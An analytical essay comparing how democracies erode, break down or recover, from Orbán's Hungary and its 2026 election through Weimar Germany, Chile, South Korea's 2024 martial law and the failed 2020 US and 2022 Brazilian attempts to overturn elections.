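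He used this power quickly. Parliament passed new media laws in 2010 and adopted a new constitution and electoral law in 2011. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and ended the opposition's say in nominating them. In 2012 it lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which opened up senior posts across the courts.

*Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes how Fidesz then used its majorities to choose key office-holders in the Constitutional Court, the supreme court, the prosecution service, the State Audit Office and the Media Council. Fidesz also passed "cardinal" laws, which a later parliament can change only with a two-thirds vote. Countries usually adopt such rules to make parties seek consensus, but in Hungary they protected Fidesz's choices from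 later governments.

Fidesz kept changing the electoral rules. A 2018 amendment exempted government communication from campaign rules, and in 2020 parliament made it harder for small parties to register national lists. In 2024 it redrew more than a third of the constituencies without an independent body, and in 2025 it abolished limits on campaign spending. From 2022 the government could also rule by decree under a "state of danger".

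Some of these changes took away the remedies for others. In several cases the supreme court found that public broadcasters had treated parties unequally, and the Constitutional Court annulled those rulings. The election commission, most of whose members owed their posts to the governing parties, refused to consider half of the complaints it received before the 2026 election, citing technical grounds. This is good evidence that damage accumulates, because each captured institution made it harder to challenge what the others did.

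The Hungarian case is weaker evidence that erosion goes unnoticed. Election monitors and constitutional experts criticised many of these laws as parliament passed them, but outside institutions responded slowly. In 2022, twelve years after Orbán took office, the Council of Europe's assembly opened its monitoring procedure and the European Union suspended part of Hungary's funding.

Hungary lost an average of 0.028 a year on the Liberal Democracy Index, but the decline seems to have been uneven. There was a burst of large legal changes in the first two or three years, then many smaller ones, many of which protected or extended the earlier changes. A very large increase in the government's legal power produced the burst, so it does not show that the institutions had suddenly become more fragile.

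V-Dem dates the end of Hungarian democracy to 2018, eight years after Fidesz crossed the legal threshold. But in 2026, voters removed the government.

### Why the 2026 election could remove the government

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, defeated Orbán. In the final count, Tisza won 53.18 percent of the list vote, and Fidesz and its ally won 38.61 percent (XpatLoop, *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary*, 2026). Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, according to the election office's final figure (Szakacs, *Magyar’s parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*, 2026). Fidesz and its ally fell to 52 seats, and the far-right Our Homeland won six.

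The turnout figures in this table come from KSH's *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (2026), published by Hungary's statistical office.

| Election | Winner | List vote | Seats | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz and ally | 53% | 68% | 64% |
| 2014 | Fidesz and ally | 45% | 67% | 62% |
| 2018 | Fidesz and ally | 49% | 67% | 70% |
| 2022 | Fidesz and ally | 54% | 68% | 70% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% | 80% |

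Fidesz had kept an electoral system that heavily rewards the largest party, and in 2026 the largest party was Tisza. Voters elect 106 members of parliament in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins. If Fidesz had 45 percent of the vote in every constituency, it would win all 106 against two rivals with 30 and 25 percent, but none against a single rival with 55 percent. At least four opposition parties withdrew from the party-list contest to consolidate support against Orbán, and Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies. If parliament's three party groups had shared the seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109, short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution.

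The government had tilted the contest but still let its main challenger compete and the votes be counted. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the international election monitors, found "no level playing field". Public television gave the government and Fidesz about 65 percent of the airtime in its main news coverage and portrayed Tisza mostly negatively, while AI-generated videos attacked the opposition online. Yet candidates could campaign freely. Observers rated voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited and found virtually all the counts transparent.

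ODIHR had serious concerns about the reliability of the postal voter register, but postal votes could not have changed the result. About 337,000 people voted by post, and Tisza led the list vote by nearly 930,000. Orbán conceded, but such a large defeat was hard to dispute, so his concession doesn't show whether he would have accepted a narrow loss.

Stagnation, high inflation and a presidential pardon in a child-abuse case had weakened Fidesz, but Hungarians had been dissatisfied before. *Breaking the Spell*, the advocacy group D-Hub's account of the campaign, puts more weight on expectations. Even unhappy voters had long assumed that Orbán would win, but by 2025 more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and over 2,500 local groups campaigned for his party, which helped him reach voters without the public broadcaster.

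This account fits the coordination models, in which people act once they expect enough others to do so. It also means Fidesz's position was weaker than its control of institutions suggested. But D-Hub wrote the account after the result, when any successful campaign looks decisive.

### Repair through the same majority

Tisza now had the legal power that Orbán had used to dismantle checks. Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026) records that Magyar demanded the resignations of the president, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the Constitutional Court and the competition authority. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Bayer notes in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (2026) that the limit will also apply to Magyar, but it counts earlier terms and so prevents Orbán from returning.

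A broader constitutional amendment followed on 13 July, removing five constitutional judges and ending the term of President Tamás Sulyok, who signed it despite his objections. According to *Toroczkai László* (2026), a critical report from the Hungarian broadcaster HírTv, parliament removed some of the judges by introducing an age limit of 70. Fidesz refused to nominate replacements. The parliamentary committee rejected Our Homeland's five candidates and put forward only Tisza's.

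Fidesz's main objection is that Tisza wrote rules to fit particular people and applied them retroactively. In an Infostart interview, *amit a Tisza Párt tett, az objektív mérce szerint nem védhető* (2026), Fidesz MP Balázs Hidvéghi pointed out that the constitution already had a procedure for removing a president who broke the law. He also objected to new limits on parliamentary service, which could keep many of Tisza's opponents from standing again. Fidesz had done much the same to the courts after 2010, which weakens its standing as a critic but doesn't refute the objection. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) considered the dismissals dangerous but necessary.

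The new government also dissolved sixteen foundations that held public assets and created an agency to recover stolen assets. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, a Czech review of the Hungarian government's first six months, reports its claim that the dissolutions returned assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to state control. Fidesz complains that people can challenge some of the agency's measures only to a limited extent.

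The EU lifted its rule-of-law measures against Hungary on 13 October. Vallach reports in *McGrath* that the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in November that nobody had reported undue pressure on judges since May. He still wanted reforms to party finance, lobbying and the oversight of secret surveillance. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sent a delegation to Budapest in October to examine the July amendment.

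By early December the government had removed many of Orbán's appointees but had done less to build checks on Tisza. The Constitutional Court did strike down parts of a law on state-linked assets, partly because they violated the rights of minority investors. Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar* quotes the prime minister's reply that oligarchs were lobbying everywhere and that he would end the matter within days. A government that can amend the constitution alone can often get around such a ruling.

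The electoral system that turned 53 percent of the vote into 71 percent of the seats was also still in place. *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Magyar opened the drafting process on 2 December and had promised a new constitution and electoral law by 2030. The electoral law will be an important test, because under a fairer one Tisza would probably lose its power to amend the constitution on its own.

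### Poland's slower repair

Poland began its recovery with less damage than Hungary but repaired its courts more slowly. The Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023 but never had the votes to amend the constitution. It took control of the Constitutional Tribunal through disputed appointments, then gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges. The opposition defeated it in the October 2023 election, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December.

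Tusk's coalition won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, but it needed 276 to override a presidential veto if every member voted. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could therefore block legislation to repair the institutions until his term ended in 2025. His elected successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had the party's support. The Tribunal's judges had long terms, and thousands of other judges owed their posts to the reorganised council. If the government treated all those appointments as void, it risked casting doubt on a very large number of judgments.

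The government got around some of these obstacles. In December 2023 it used company law to replace the management of public television and radio, and in 2024 it stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. Critics said it was breaking the law to restore it, an argument similar to the one about Tisza's dismissals. Magyar can use a constitutional majority to override legal obstacles, whereas Tusk has had to bargain with the president or use disputed legal methods.

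Observers could have called the capture of the Tribunal in 2015 and 2016 a threshold, since it removed the main court that could annul unconstitutional laws. They would have been right to expect the damage to outlast the party that caused it, though the capture was not a point of no return, because elections still changed the government. Poland is not clear evidence of hysteresis, because the veto and the judges' terms explain much of the delay. With a friendly president or the 276 votes to override a veto, Tusk could have undone the same level of erosion much faster.

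In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele (2026) sees Poland as still moving back and forth between autocracy and democracy. She expects Hungary to face a harder task, despite Magyar's majority, because four terms of Fidesz rule left its institutions compromised and the state short of money.

### Elections that stopped removing leaders

Venezuela's elections lost their power in stages. The 1999 constitution limited presidential terms and gave voters a new right to recall the president. Opponents attempted a coup against Chávez in 2002 and boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which left his supporters in control of the legislature. He lost a constitutional referendum in 2007 but won another in 2009 that abolished term limits. Cleary and Öztürk end their Venezuelan case that year and classify it as an authoritarian takeover.

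An observer could have named the 2009 referendum as a threshold at the time, but opponents could still win elections afterwards. In December 2015, when Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, was president, they won a two-thirds majority in the legislature. The Supreme Court then blocked the legislature's laws, and in 2017 Maduro created a rival assembly that took over the legislature's powers. After the July 2024 presidential election, the authorities declared Maduro the winner without publishing results for each polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from most stations, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, far ahead.

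The decisive change seems to have come after 2015, when Venezuela's government stopped letting election winners use their power. People who had given up on Venezuelan democracy in 2009 were right about where it was heading, but they dismissed its elections too early. The earlier erosion probably mattered, because Maduro relied on a court and an election authority that Chávez's movement had already captured. His worst electoral defeat also gave him a reason to act openly, so both gradual erosion and a sudden shock contributed to the breakdown.

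Turkey shows that crossing a legal threshold can have little effect while another check still works. Erdoğan's party won a parliamentary supermajority in 2002, but at first it avoided major constitutional changes because it feared conflict with the army and the secular opposition. His opponents did not know what he intended. In 1996 he had compared democracy to a streetcar that one leaves at the right stop. Cleary and Öztürk relate that after he came to power, Turkish generals invited him to a briefing and asked what he meant. The generals had met to discuss the threat he posed but could not agree on a response.

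The balance shifted in Erdoğan's favor over the next fifteen years. He survived an attempt by prosecutors to ban his party in 2008 and a coup attempt by soldiers in 2016. Large purges followed, and in 2017 voters narrowly approved a powerful executive presidency. Many observers saw that referendum as the end of Turkish democracy, and Cleary and Öztürk date Erdoğan's takeover to the same year. Yet the opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul's mayoral election in 2019, won the rerun after the authorities annulled the first vote, and won again in 2024.

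In March 2025 İmamoğlu's university cancelled the degree he needed to run for president. Police detained him the next day. On the day his party voted to nominate him, a court jailed him on corruption charges, which he denies. Erdoğan had long used state media and public money against his rivals, but jailing the leading challenger limited voters' choice more than further hostile coverage would have. Hungary's government never jailed Magyar. If the authorities keep İmamoğlu off the ballot, his arrest may prove a better marker of when Turkey lost competitive presidential elections than the 2017 referendum. Observers could recognise the arrest's importance at once, but only a later election can show whether an opposition candidate can still win.

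### Judging a point of no return

Laebens describes a hegemonic phase, which a leader may reach after two or more terms and in which he is unlikely to be removed by ordinary means. Hungary is a difficult case for this idea because Orbán lost after four consecutive terms. One exception does not prove her wrong, but it shows that long rule and captured institutions are not enough to identify a point of no return.

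Whether Hungary counts as a breakdown also depends on the definition. Cleary and Öztürk say that democracy survived if a normal election eventually replaces the leader, as happened in Hungary in 2026. By V-Dem's rules, Hungary had already been an autocracy for eight years. A researcher who calls Hungary a breakdown may be right that conditions were unfair but wrong to infer that voters could no longer change the government.

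Even careful judgements made soon after a crisis have later looked mistaken. Cleary and Öztürk expected Bolivia to become an autocracy after Morales fell, though they allowed for a recovery. They described Ecuador's democracy as growing stronger after Correa. V-Dem now counts Bolivia as a restored democracy and Ecuador as close to a new decline.

It is also too early to say that Hungary has recovered. Scheppele cites research finding that, over the last thirty years, 90 percent of democracies that turned back from autocratic capture declined again within five years. V-Dem finds that democracies rarely regain their earlier level after more than ten years of decline and a breakdown. Hungary's decline had lasted sixteen years when Orbán lost, so a return to its 2009 score would be a clear exception.

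## Sudden breakdowns, and whether erosion came first

The takeovers in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey lasted years, so some erosion was bound to come before the end. Sudden breakdowns are a harder test of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which implies that even democracies that fell within days or weeks had been weakening for a long time.

### How democracies lose the capacity to act

The political scientist Juan Linz described this kind of weakening in a 1978 study of European and Latin American democracies. According to Democracy Paradox's *Juan Linz* (2020), he thought a breakdown began when a democracy lost its legitimacy, and that a crisis alone was not enough. In a passage that Carleton College reproduces, the process starts with problems no government can solve and a "disloyal opposition" ready to use them against the system. Governments then lose efficacy (the ability to find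 solutions) and effectiveness (the ability to carry them out), especially when dealing with violence. Rumours spread, crowds fill the streets, and parts of society begin to excuse the violence. *La quiebra de las democracias*, the Spanish edition of his study, describes the next stages as a loss of power and a power vacuum, which end in a transfer of power or a confrontation.

The governments Linz describes can hardly govern, whereas a leader engaged in executive aggrandizement faces too few limits. Both conditions reduce what Kasirzadeh calls resilience. Scores for courts and legislatures would fall under aggrandizement, but they could easily fail to show that a government is this weak.

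Moss, Fung and Westad (2024), in *When Democracy Breaks*, compared eleven breakdowns, from Athens in 411 BCE to modern Venezuela. They concluded that a long period of erosion almost always came first, although seven of the breakdowns looked sudden and four looked gradual. In all eleven, antidemocratic politicians had gained ground, political violence was significant and polarization was intense. Argentina's army seized power in March 1976, for example, but the political scientist Scott Mainwaring argues in the book that little real democracy remained by late 1975. In Czechoslovakia, Communists had controlled the police for almost three years before their coup of 1948.

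### Germany, 1930 to 1933

In 1918 and 1919, Germany's Social Democrats left the old empire's officers and officials in place in return for their acceptance of the new republican government, according to *Weimar Germany and the Fragility of Democracy* (Weitz 2024), a chapter of the same book. Judges went on to punish left-wing violence severely and right-wing violence lightly. Even so, the republic seemed fairly secure in 1928, when the Nazis won only 2.6 percent of the vote.

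The Depression then left a third of the workforce unemployed by 1932. The governing coalition split over unemployment insurance, and the Nazi vote rose to 18.3 percent in the 1930 election. No government could find a majority, so President Paul von Hindenburg used Article 48, the constitution's emergency clause, to let the chancellor legislate by decree. Parliament passed 98 laws in 1930, but in 1931 the government issued 42 emergency decrees, according to Schneider (1953). The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* reports that Hindenburg invoked the article sixty times in 1932.

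Germany's scores on the Liberal Democracy Index, which Moss and colleagues cite, hardly reflect this decline.

| Year | Score | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 0.495 | Parliament governs under a new constitution |
| 1930 | 0.430 | Rule by decree begins |
| 1931 | 0.472 | Decrees increasingly replace parliament's laws |
| 1932 | 0.430 | Rule by decree continues |
| 1933 | 0.089 | Hitler becomes chancellor and takes over lawmaking |
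| 1934 | 0.021 | The Nazis rule a one-party state |

Germany's score fell by 0.065 over twelve years, then by 0.341 in a single year. It rose in 1931, while parliament was losing its main function. In 1932 it was still higher than the United States' score in 1920. Anyone relying on these numbers would conclude that a moderately healthy democracy had collapsed almost without warning.

A small group of landowners, businessmen and officers persuaded Hindenburg that they could use the Nazis, and he appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire in the parliament building in February, Hitler obtained emergency powers and suspended civil liberties. In March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the government to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution (translated in CSU Stanislaus' *Nazi Enabling Act*).

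The Nazis kept the Communists out of the vote on the Enabling Act, and every Social Democrat present opposed it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Enabling Act of 1933*. Surf Wiki, which copies the same encyclopedia, gives the result as 444 to 94, with 109 members absent. The act needed two-thirds of the votes, and it would have passed even if every absent member had attended and voted no, since 444 is more than two-thirds of all 647 members. The exclusions therefore did not decide the result, though threats may have changed how some of the 444 voted.

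Stronger checks could plausibly have stopped Hitler. A president loyal to the constitution could have refused to appoint him, as Hindenburg himself had done in 1932, and a loyal police force could have protected the March vote. Historians disagree about how early the outcome was settled. Weitz writes that in some ways the republic "was already overthrown in 1930". Washington Examiner's *False echoes of Weimar* reports that the historian Volker Ullrich disagrees, because "there was no direct path from 1930 to January 30, 1933". Weitz's own account partly supports Ullrich. The Nazi vote fell from 37.4 to 33.1 percent between July and November 1932, and Weitz can imagine the party falling apart at that point. Hitler's appointment was not inevitable, though erosion made it far more dangerous.

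### Chile's two coup attempts in 1973

Chile in 1973 had the oldest democracy in Latin America, in place since the 1930s. The historian Marian Schlotterbeck, whose chapter Moss and colleagues summarise, argues that the democracy's stability depended on an unspoken bargain to leave the large rural estates alone. It had also involved repression, as in the late 1940s, when the government outlawed the Communist Party and sent thousands of its members to internment camps. A land reform law in 1967 and the election of the socialist Salvador Allende in 1970 ended the bargain.

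By 1973 Allende could not get his programme through Congress, which his opponents controlled, but they did not have the votes to remove him. The Christian Democrats, the main party of the centre, called for the army to intervene. The United States government was also secretly working to bring Allende down.

Chile's Congress and courts were still strong enough to oppose the president, and they did. But the army's neutrality and the centre's willingness to wait for the next election had weakened. This fits Linz's account well, but it looks nothing like a leader gradually removing the checks on himself.

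Chile also allows a rough comparison between coup attempts that met different levels of resistance. On 29 June an armoured regiment attacked the presidential palace, and troops under the army commander, Carlos Prats, defeated it within hours. Prats resigned in August after losing the support of his fellow generals, and Augusto Pinochet replaced him. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende. An army commander who had kept the other generals loyal might have prevented the September coup too. But that coup was far larger than the June attack, so we can't tell how much weaker resistance contributed to its success.

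### Popular presidents and unpopular parliaments

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 as an outsider with few supporters in Congress. Hyperinflation had wiped out savings, the Shining Path insurgency had been killing people for a decade, and voters had largely abandoned the established parties. In 1991 Congress gave him temporary power to legislate by decree, then resisted some of his decrees. On 5 April 1992 he closed Congress, suspended the constitution and purged the courts, with the army's support. In polls, roughly four in five Peruvians approved.

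Fujimori's conflict with Congress was the immediate trigger, but it was dangerous because so few people were willing to defend Congress. A stronger court might not have been enough, since he also closed the tribunal that reviewed whether laws were constitutional. Pressure from other countries in the Americas led him to hold elections for a new assembly that November, but he still dominated Peruvian politics until 2000.

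A year later, on 25 May 1993, President Jorge Serrano tried the same thing in Guatemala, dissolving Congress and the Supreme Court. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, business leaders and foreign governments opposed him, and the army eventually enforced the ruling. He was out of office in about a week. Guatemala's democracy was young, and the country was still fighting a civil war, so its institutions were not obviously stronger than Peru's. But Serrano lacked Fujimori's popularity and the army's lasting support. The contrast suggests that the success of a self-coup depends less on the general level of erosion than on whether the public and the army will support a court that rules against the president.

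Tunisia had no such court. Its 2014 constitution provided for one, but parliament spent years failing to agree on the judges. When parliament changed the rules in 2021 to make agreement easier, President Kais Saied refused to sign. Meanwhile, short-lived governments struggled with unemployment and then with the pandemic. On 25 July 2021, after a day of protests, Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He cited an emergency article of the constitution, though that article required parliament to remain in session. Soldiers blocked the parliament building, and crowds celebrated.

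Tunisia's most important legal check, a constitutional court, had therefore never existed and could not have eroded. Such a court might have declared the suspension unlawful and given opponents a ruling to rally around. It is much less certain that the army would have obeyed the court rather than a popular president. Elections resumed in 2022, but Nord and colleagues judge that Saied designed them to legitimise his rule, and most parties boycotted them.

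El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, tried to override the same institutions twice. In February 2020 he took armed soldiers into the legislature to demand approval of a security loan. Legislators did not approve it, and the Supreme Court ordered him not to use the army that way. A year later his party won 56 of the 84 seats. On its first day, in May 2021, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the court's constitutional chamber. The replacement judges then allowed him to run for a second consecutive term, despite the constitution's ban.

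By 2025 El Salvador had lost 0.375 on the Liberal Democracy Index, close to the 0.408 lost by Burkina Faso, where soldiers seized power in 2022. El Salvador's coup-like fall between 2019 and 2021 happened without a military overthrow. Voters tired of corruption and gang violence under the old parties gave Bukele a legislature that could lawfully appoint and dismiss judges, and it used that power immediately.

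The courts and legislature had resisted Bukele in 2020, so his party's landslide in 2021 did more to remove them as obstacles than years of gradual erosion had. Different rules might have slowed him down. For instance, if El Salvador had elected only half its legislature at a time, a single election could not have given his party so many seats, though his popularity might have won it the other half at the next vote.

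### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The military then banned all political activity, including parliament's. Yoon had spent months in deadlock with an opposition majority, vetoing more than twenty of its bills while it impeached officials and cut his budget. Prosecutors had raided news organisations that criticised him, and V-Dem had reported a decline in the country's democracy. But elections, courts and the press still worked, and his opponents had won the parliamentary election that April.

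The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demand it. Yoon's opponents therefore needed 151 of the 300 members in the chamber before soldiers could stop them. Police closed the gates, so some members climbed the fence. Staff barricaded the doors with furniture. Shortly after 1 a.m., all 190 members who had got in, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon complied at about 4:30 a.m.

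Several officers had slowed the operation. An officer in charge of Seoul's airspace delayed the special forces' helicopters by about forty minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. The special forces' commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon ordered him to drag members out of the chamber and that he did not do it. Yoon denies giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of going on to parliament. At the intelligence service, deputy director Hong Jang-won said he refused to help arrest politicians.

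Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, on its second attempt. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him, noting that protesters had helped parliament vote in time to lift martial law, as had the passivity of soldiers and police. His opponent Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed. In February 2026 a Seoul trial court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It sentenced his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years.

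South Korea shows that a president can attempt a sudden seizure of power in a democracy whose main checks still work. Those checks defeated Yoon's attempt, because the vote gave soldiers and officials a clear legal reason to stop. They succeeded only narrowly, so weaker checks might well have failed. If the helicopters had arrived on time, the soldiers might have reached the chamber before the vote. Yoon's unpopularity also helped. Fewer than one in five South Koreans approved of him before he acted, far less support than Fujimori or Saied had.

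### The problem of hindsight

Once a democracy has collapsed, it is easy to find signs of erosion in its past. Moss and colleagues recognise this problem. They studied no democracies that survived, and they suspect that nearly every democracy has some erosion at nearly all times. They also look back a long way. Their chapter on the American Civil War traces the erosion back more than thirty years, to when Southern states began banning criticism of slavery, and few countries could go that long without something that would later look like a warning.

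Suppose researchers study ten sudden breakdowns and find intense polarization and political violence before every one. If 10 of 90 comparable democracies that survived had the same problems, half of the troubled democracies collapsed, and these problems are a serious warning sign. If 80 of the 90 had them, only one in nine collapsed. A study of the ten breakdowns alone would produce the same result in both cases.

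Many democracies have had similar troubles without collapsing. The United States went into the Depression with electoral corruption and brutal violence against Black Americans, but its voters responded to the crisis by voting out the governing party. In Finland, armed supporters of the far-right Lapua movement gathered at Mäntsälä in 1932 and went home after the president appealed to them on the radio. Colombia had a large insurgency, and assassins killed three presidential candidates before its 1990 election, but no president closed its Congress as Fujimori did in neighbouring Peru. In Lesotho, soldiers tried to overthrow the government in 2014 and political assassinations followed, yet the country held a free and fair election in 2022.

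The usual explanations do not clearly separate the democracies that survived from those that collapsed. Moss and colleagues compare Germany with the United States in 1932. Germany's democracy was younger and more polarized, which should have made it more vulnerable. But it also had less inequality and, arguably, a parliamentary system, both of which researchers usually associate with survival. Moss and colleagues suspect that Americans were more committed to democracy, but no opinion surveys from the time can confirm it.

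A fair comparison would start with countries that had reached a similar level of erosion by a given date, whatever happened to them afterwards. It would measure erosion using records made at the time, so that hindsight did not influence the ratings. Researchers would need to decide in advance how many years of decline count, record lost capacity to govern separately from weakened checks on power, and match countries by the size of the shock they faced. The sample should include failed attempts, such as those to overturn elections in the United States and Brazil, and countries where nobody tried.

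## The 2020 election in the United States and the 2022 election in Brazil

In the United States in 2020 and Brazil in 2022, the sitting president lost an election, claimed fraud and tried to stay in power. Studies of democratic breakdown usually leave out failed attempts like these. V-Dem's democracy scores for both countries had been falling for several years, but their checks on presidential power still worked.

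| Stage | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Claims before the vote | During 2020, Donald Trump says mail voting will produce fraud; on 31 October his adviser Steve Bannon says he will simply declare victory | From mid-2021, Jair Bolsonaro attacks the voting machines; on 18 July 2022 he repeats the claims to foreign ambassadors |
| Vote | 3 November 2020; news organisations name Joe Biden the winner on 7 November | Runoff on 30 October 2022; the electoral court names Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva the winner that evening |
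| Court challenges | Trump and his allies lose about 60 lawsuits; the Supreme Court rejects the largest on 11 December | The electoral court rejects the main challenge on 23 November |
| Pressure on officials | November to 6 January: state officials, the Justice Department, the vice president | December: the commanders of the armed forces |
| Attack | 6 January 2021, while Congress counts the electoral votes | 8 January 2023, a week after Lula takes office |

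Much of the American evidence comes from the January 6 Select Committee, the House committee that investigated the attack. Its members were seven Democrats and two Republicans, both critics of Trump. But according to its *Executive Summary*, most of the witnesses in its hearings were Republicans, including two of Trump's attorneys general and his campaign manager. The special counsel Jack Smith, a prosecutor appointed to work independently, later described the same plan. Smith (2025), in *Final Report of the Special Counsel Under 28 C.F.R. § 600.8*, stresses that his charges remained allegations because the case never reached trial.

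### Election officials and courts

To overturn the American result, Trump needed help in at least three states. Each state chooses electors according to its own vote, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. Biden had 306. Trump's campaign organised false electors in seven states that Biden had won. Overturning the two largest of these, Pennsylvania with 20 electors and either Michigan or Georgia with 16, would still have left Biden with exactly 270, enough to win.

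In the two months after the vote, Trump and his inner circle made at least 200 attempts to pressure state and local officials, according to the January 6 Select Committee's *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes*. The title comes from Trump's call on 2 January to Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran Georgia's elections. Trump asked him to "find" one vote more than Biden's margin in the state and suggested that Raffensperger might face criminal charges. Raffensperger refused, and he could answer the fraud claims with evidence because Georgia had already recounted every ballot by hand.

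Michigan came closer to delaying certification. Its state board, with two Democrats and two Republicans, needed three votes to certify the result. One Republican abstained, and the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted with the Democrats. If he had abstained too, a court would probably have ordered the board to certify, but Trump would have gained time to lobby the state's legislators.

The courts rejected almost all of the challenges brought by Trump and his supporters. Trump had appointed eleven of the judges who ruled against him or his supporters, and judges dismissed 30 of the cases only after a hearing on the evidence. In the most ambitious suit, The Bulwark recounts, Texas asked the Supreme Court to nullify the results in Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The justices declined to hear it. The ruling was close in Wisconsin, where the state supreme court upheld Biden's victory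 by four votes to three after one conservative judge, Brian Hagedorn, sided with the three liberals.

In Brazil the main interference with voting came on polling day. The Federal Highway Police stopped buses carrying voters, especially in the northeast, where Lula was strongest. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge who also headed the electoral court, ordered the police to end the checks, and the electoral court concluded that the checks had not kept people from voting. The Supreme Court convicted the force's former head, Silvinei Vasques, in December 2025, according to Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025).

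Bolsonaro's Liberal Party then asked the electoral court to discard runoff votes from about 280,000 older machines, which would have given Bolsonaro a majority. Brazilians had used the same machines in the first round, when the party won more seats in the lower house than any other. Moraes told the party to include that round in its complaint. The party did not, so Moraes rejected the case and fined its coalition 22.9 million reais, more than $4 million.

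### The Justice Department and the vice president

Trump also wanted federal officials to support his fraud claims. On 1 December his attorney general, William Barr, said publicly that the Justice Department had found no fraud large enough to change the result. After Barr left later that month, Trump asked Barr's successor, Jeffrey Rosen, and Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, to "just say the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and Republican congressmen. They refused. Jeffrey Clark, a lower-ranking official, was willing to help. He had drafted a letter to Georgia's legislature with the false claim that the department had significant concerns about the result, and Trump offered him Rosen's job.

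A coordinated threat to resign ended this plan on 3 January. Rosen had a colleague ask the department's division heads what they would do if Clark took over, and they agreed to resign together. White House lawyers also opposed Clark. Trump told Clark that everyone would quit and that Clark would get nothing done. This resembles the coordination in Weingast's and Fearon's models. Trump could have replaced any one official who refused, but Clark could not have run the department without its leaders.

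The Senate Judiciary Committee judged that the country had been "only a half-step away" from a constitutional crisis, as quoted in beSpacific's *Senate report on President Donald Trump’s efforts to overturn the 2020 election*. That may be true of the Justice Department, but the letter would have worked only if legislatures in at least three states had acted on it. The House committee found no sign by 6 January that a majority in any of those legislatures would even try.

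That left Vice President Mike Pence, who would preside while Congress counted the electoral votes. The lawyer John Eastman proposed that Pence refuse to count Biden's votes from the seven states with false electors. Without those 84 votes, Trump would have led by 232 to 222. Eastman admitted to Pence's lawyer that the Supreme Court would reject the idea unanimously. Trump pressed Pence in private, on Twitter and in his speech on 6 January, but Pence refused.

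Pence was the only official who might have disrupted the outcome on his own, but he probably could not have kept Trump in office. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives and would have fought any attempt, and Trump's term ended on 20 January whether or not Congress had finished counting. More likely, the country would have gone two weeks without an agreed winner, and the courts and perhaps the armed forces would have had to choose between rival claims.

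### Legislators and party allies

Republican leaders in the states were more consistent than those in Congress in refusing to help Trump. When Rusty Bowers, the speaker of Arizona's lower house, asked for proof of fraud, Trump's lawyer Rudolph Giuliani eventually told him that they had "lots of theories" but no evidence. Michigan's two Republican legislative leaders listened to Trump at the White House and then announced that they would follow the normal process. Trump's supporters later surrounded Bowers's home, and one of the Michigan leaders received nearly 4,000 text messages after Trump or his team published the legislator's phone number.

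In Congress, 147 Republicans voted to reject at least one state's electors, hours after rioters drove them from the building. They included about two-thirds of the party's House members but only eight senators. No objection got more than seven votes in the Senate, so the objections would have failed even if Republicans had controlled the House.

Brazil's politicians abandoned Bolsonaro sooner. In August 2021 the lower house had already rejected his demand for printed ballots, with 229 votes for an amendment that needed 308. On election night Arthur Lira, the president of that house and a Bolsonaro ally, said that nobody should contest the voters' decision. Many of Bolsonaro's allies had just won office on the same machines, which gave them a reason to accept the count. But House Republicans had also won on the same ballots as Biden, and most of them still objected to the results.

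### Soldiers and police

The American military had almost no part in Trump's effort. On 17 December his former adviser Michael Flynn suggested on television that troops could rerun the election in states Trump had lost. The army's two most senior leaders said the next day that the military had no role in deciding an election. No evidence has emerged that Trump ordered the armed forces to keep him in office.

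On 6 January the danger came from too little force protecting the Capitol. Trump had urged supporters to come to Washington, and members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, led the attack. At 2:24 p.m., with rioters already inside, Trump tweeted that Pence had lacked courage. About ten minutes later the crowd broke a line of city police, who made the first fighting withdrawal in their force's history. Rioters came within 40 feet of Pence as the Secret Service moved him to safety. National Guard troops arrived more than three hours after the Capitol's police chief had asked for them. Congress resumed that evening and confirmed Biden's victory before dawn.

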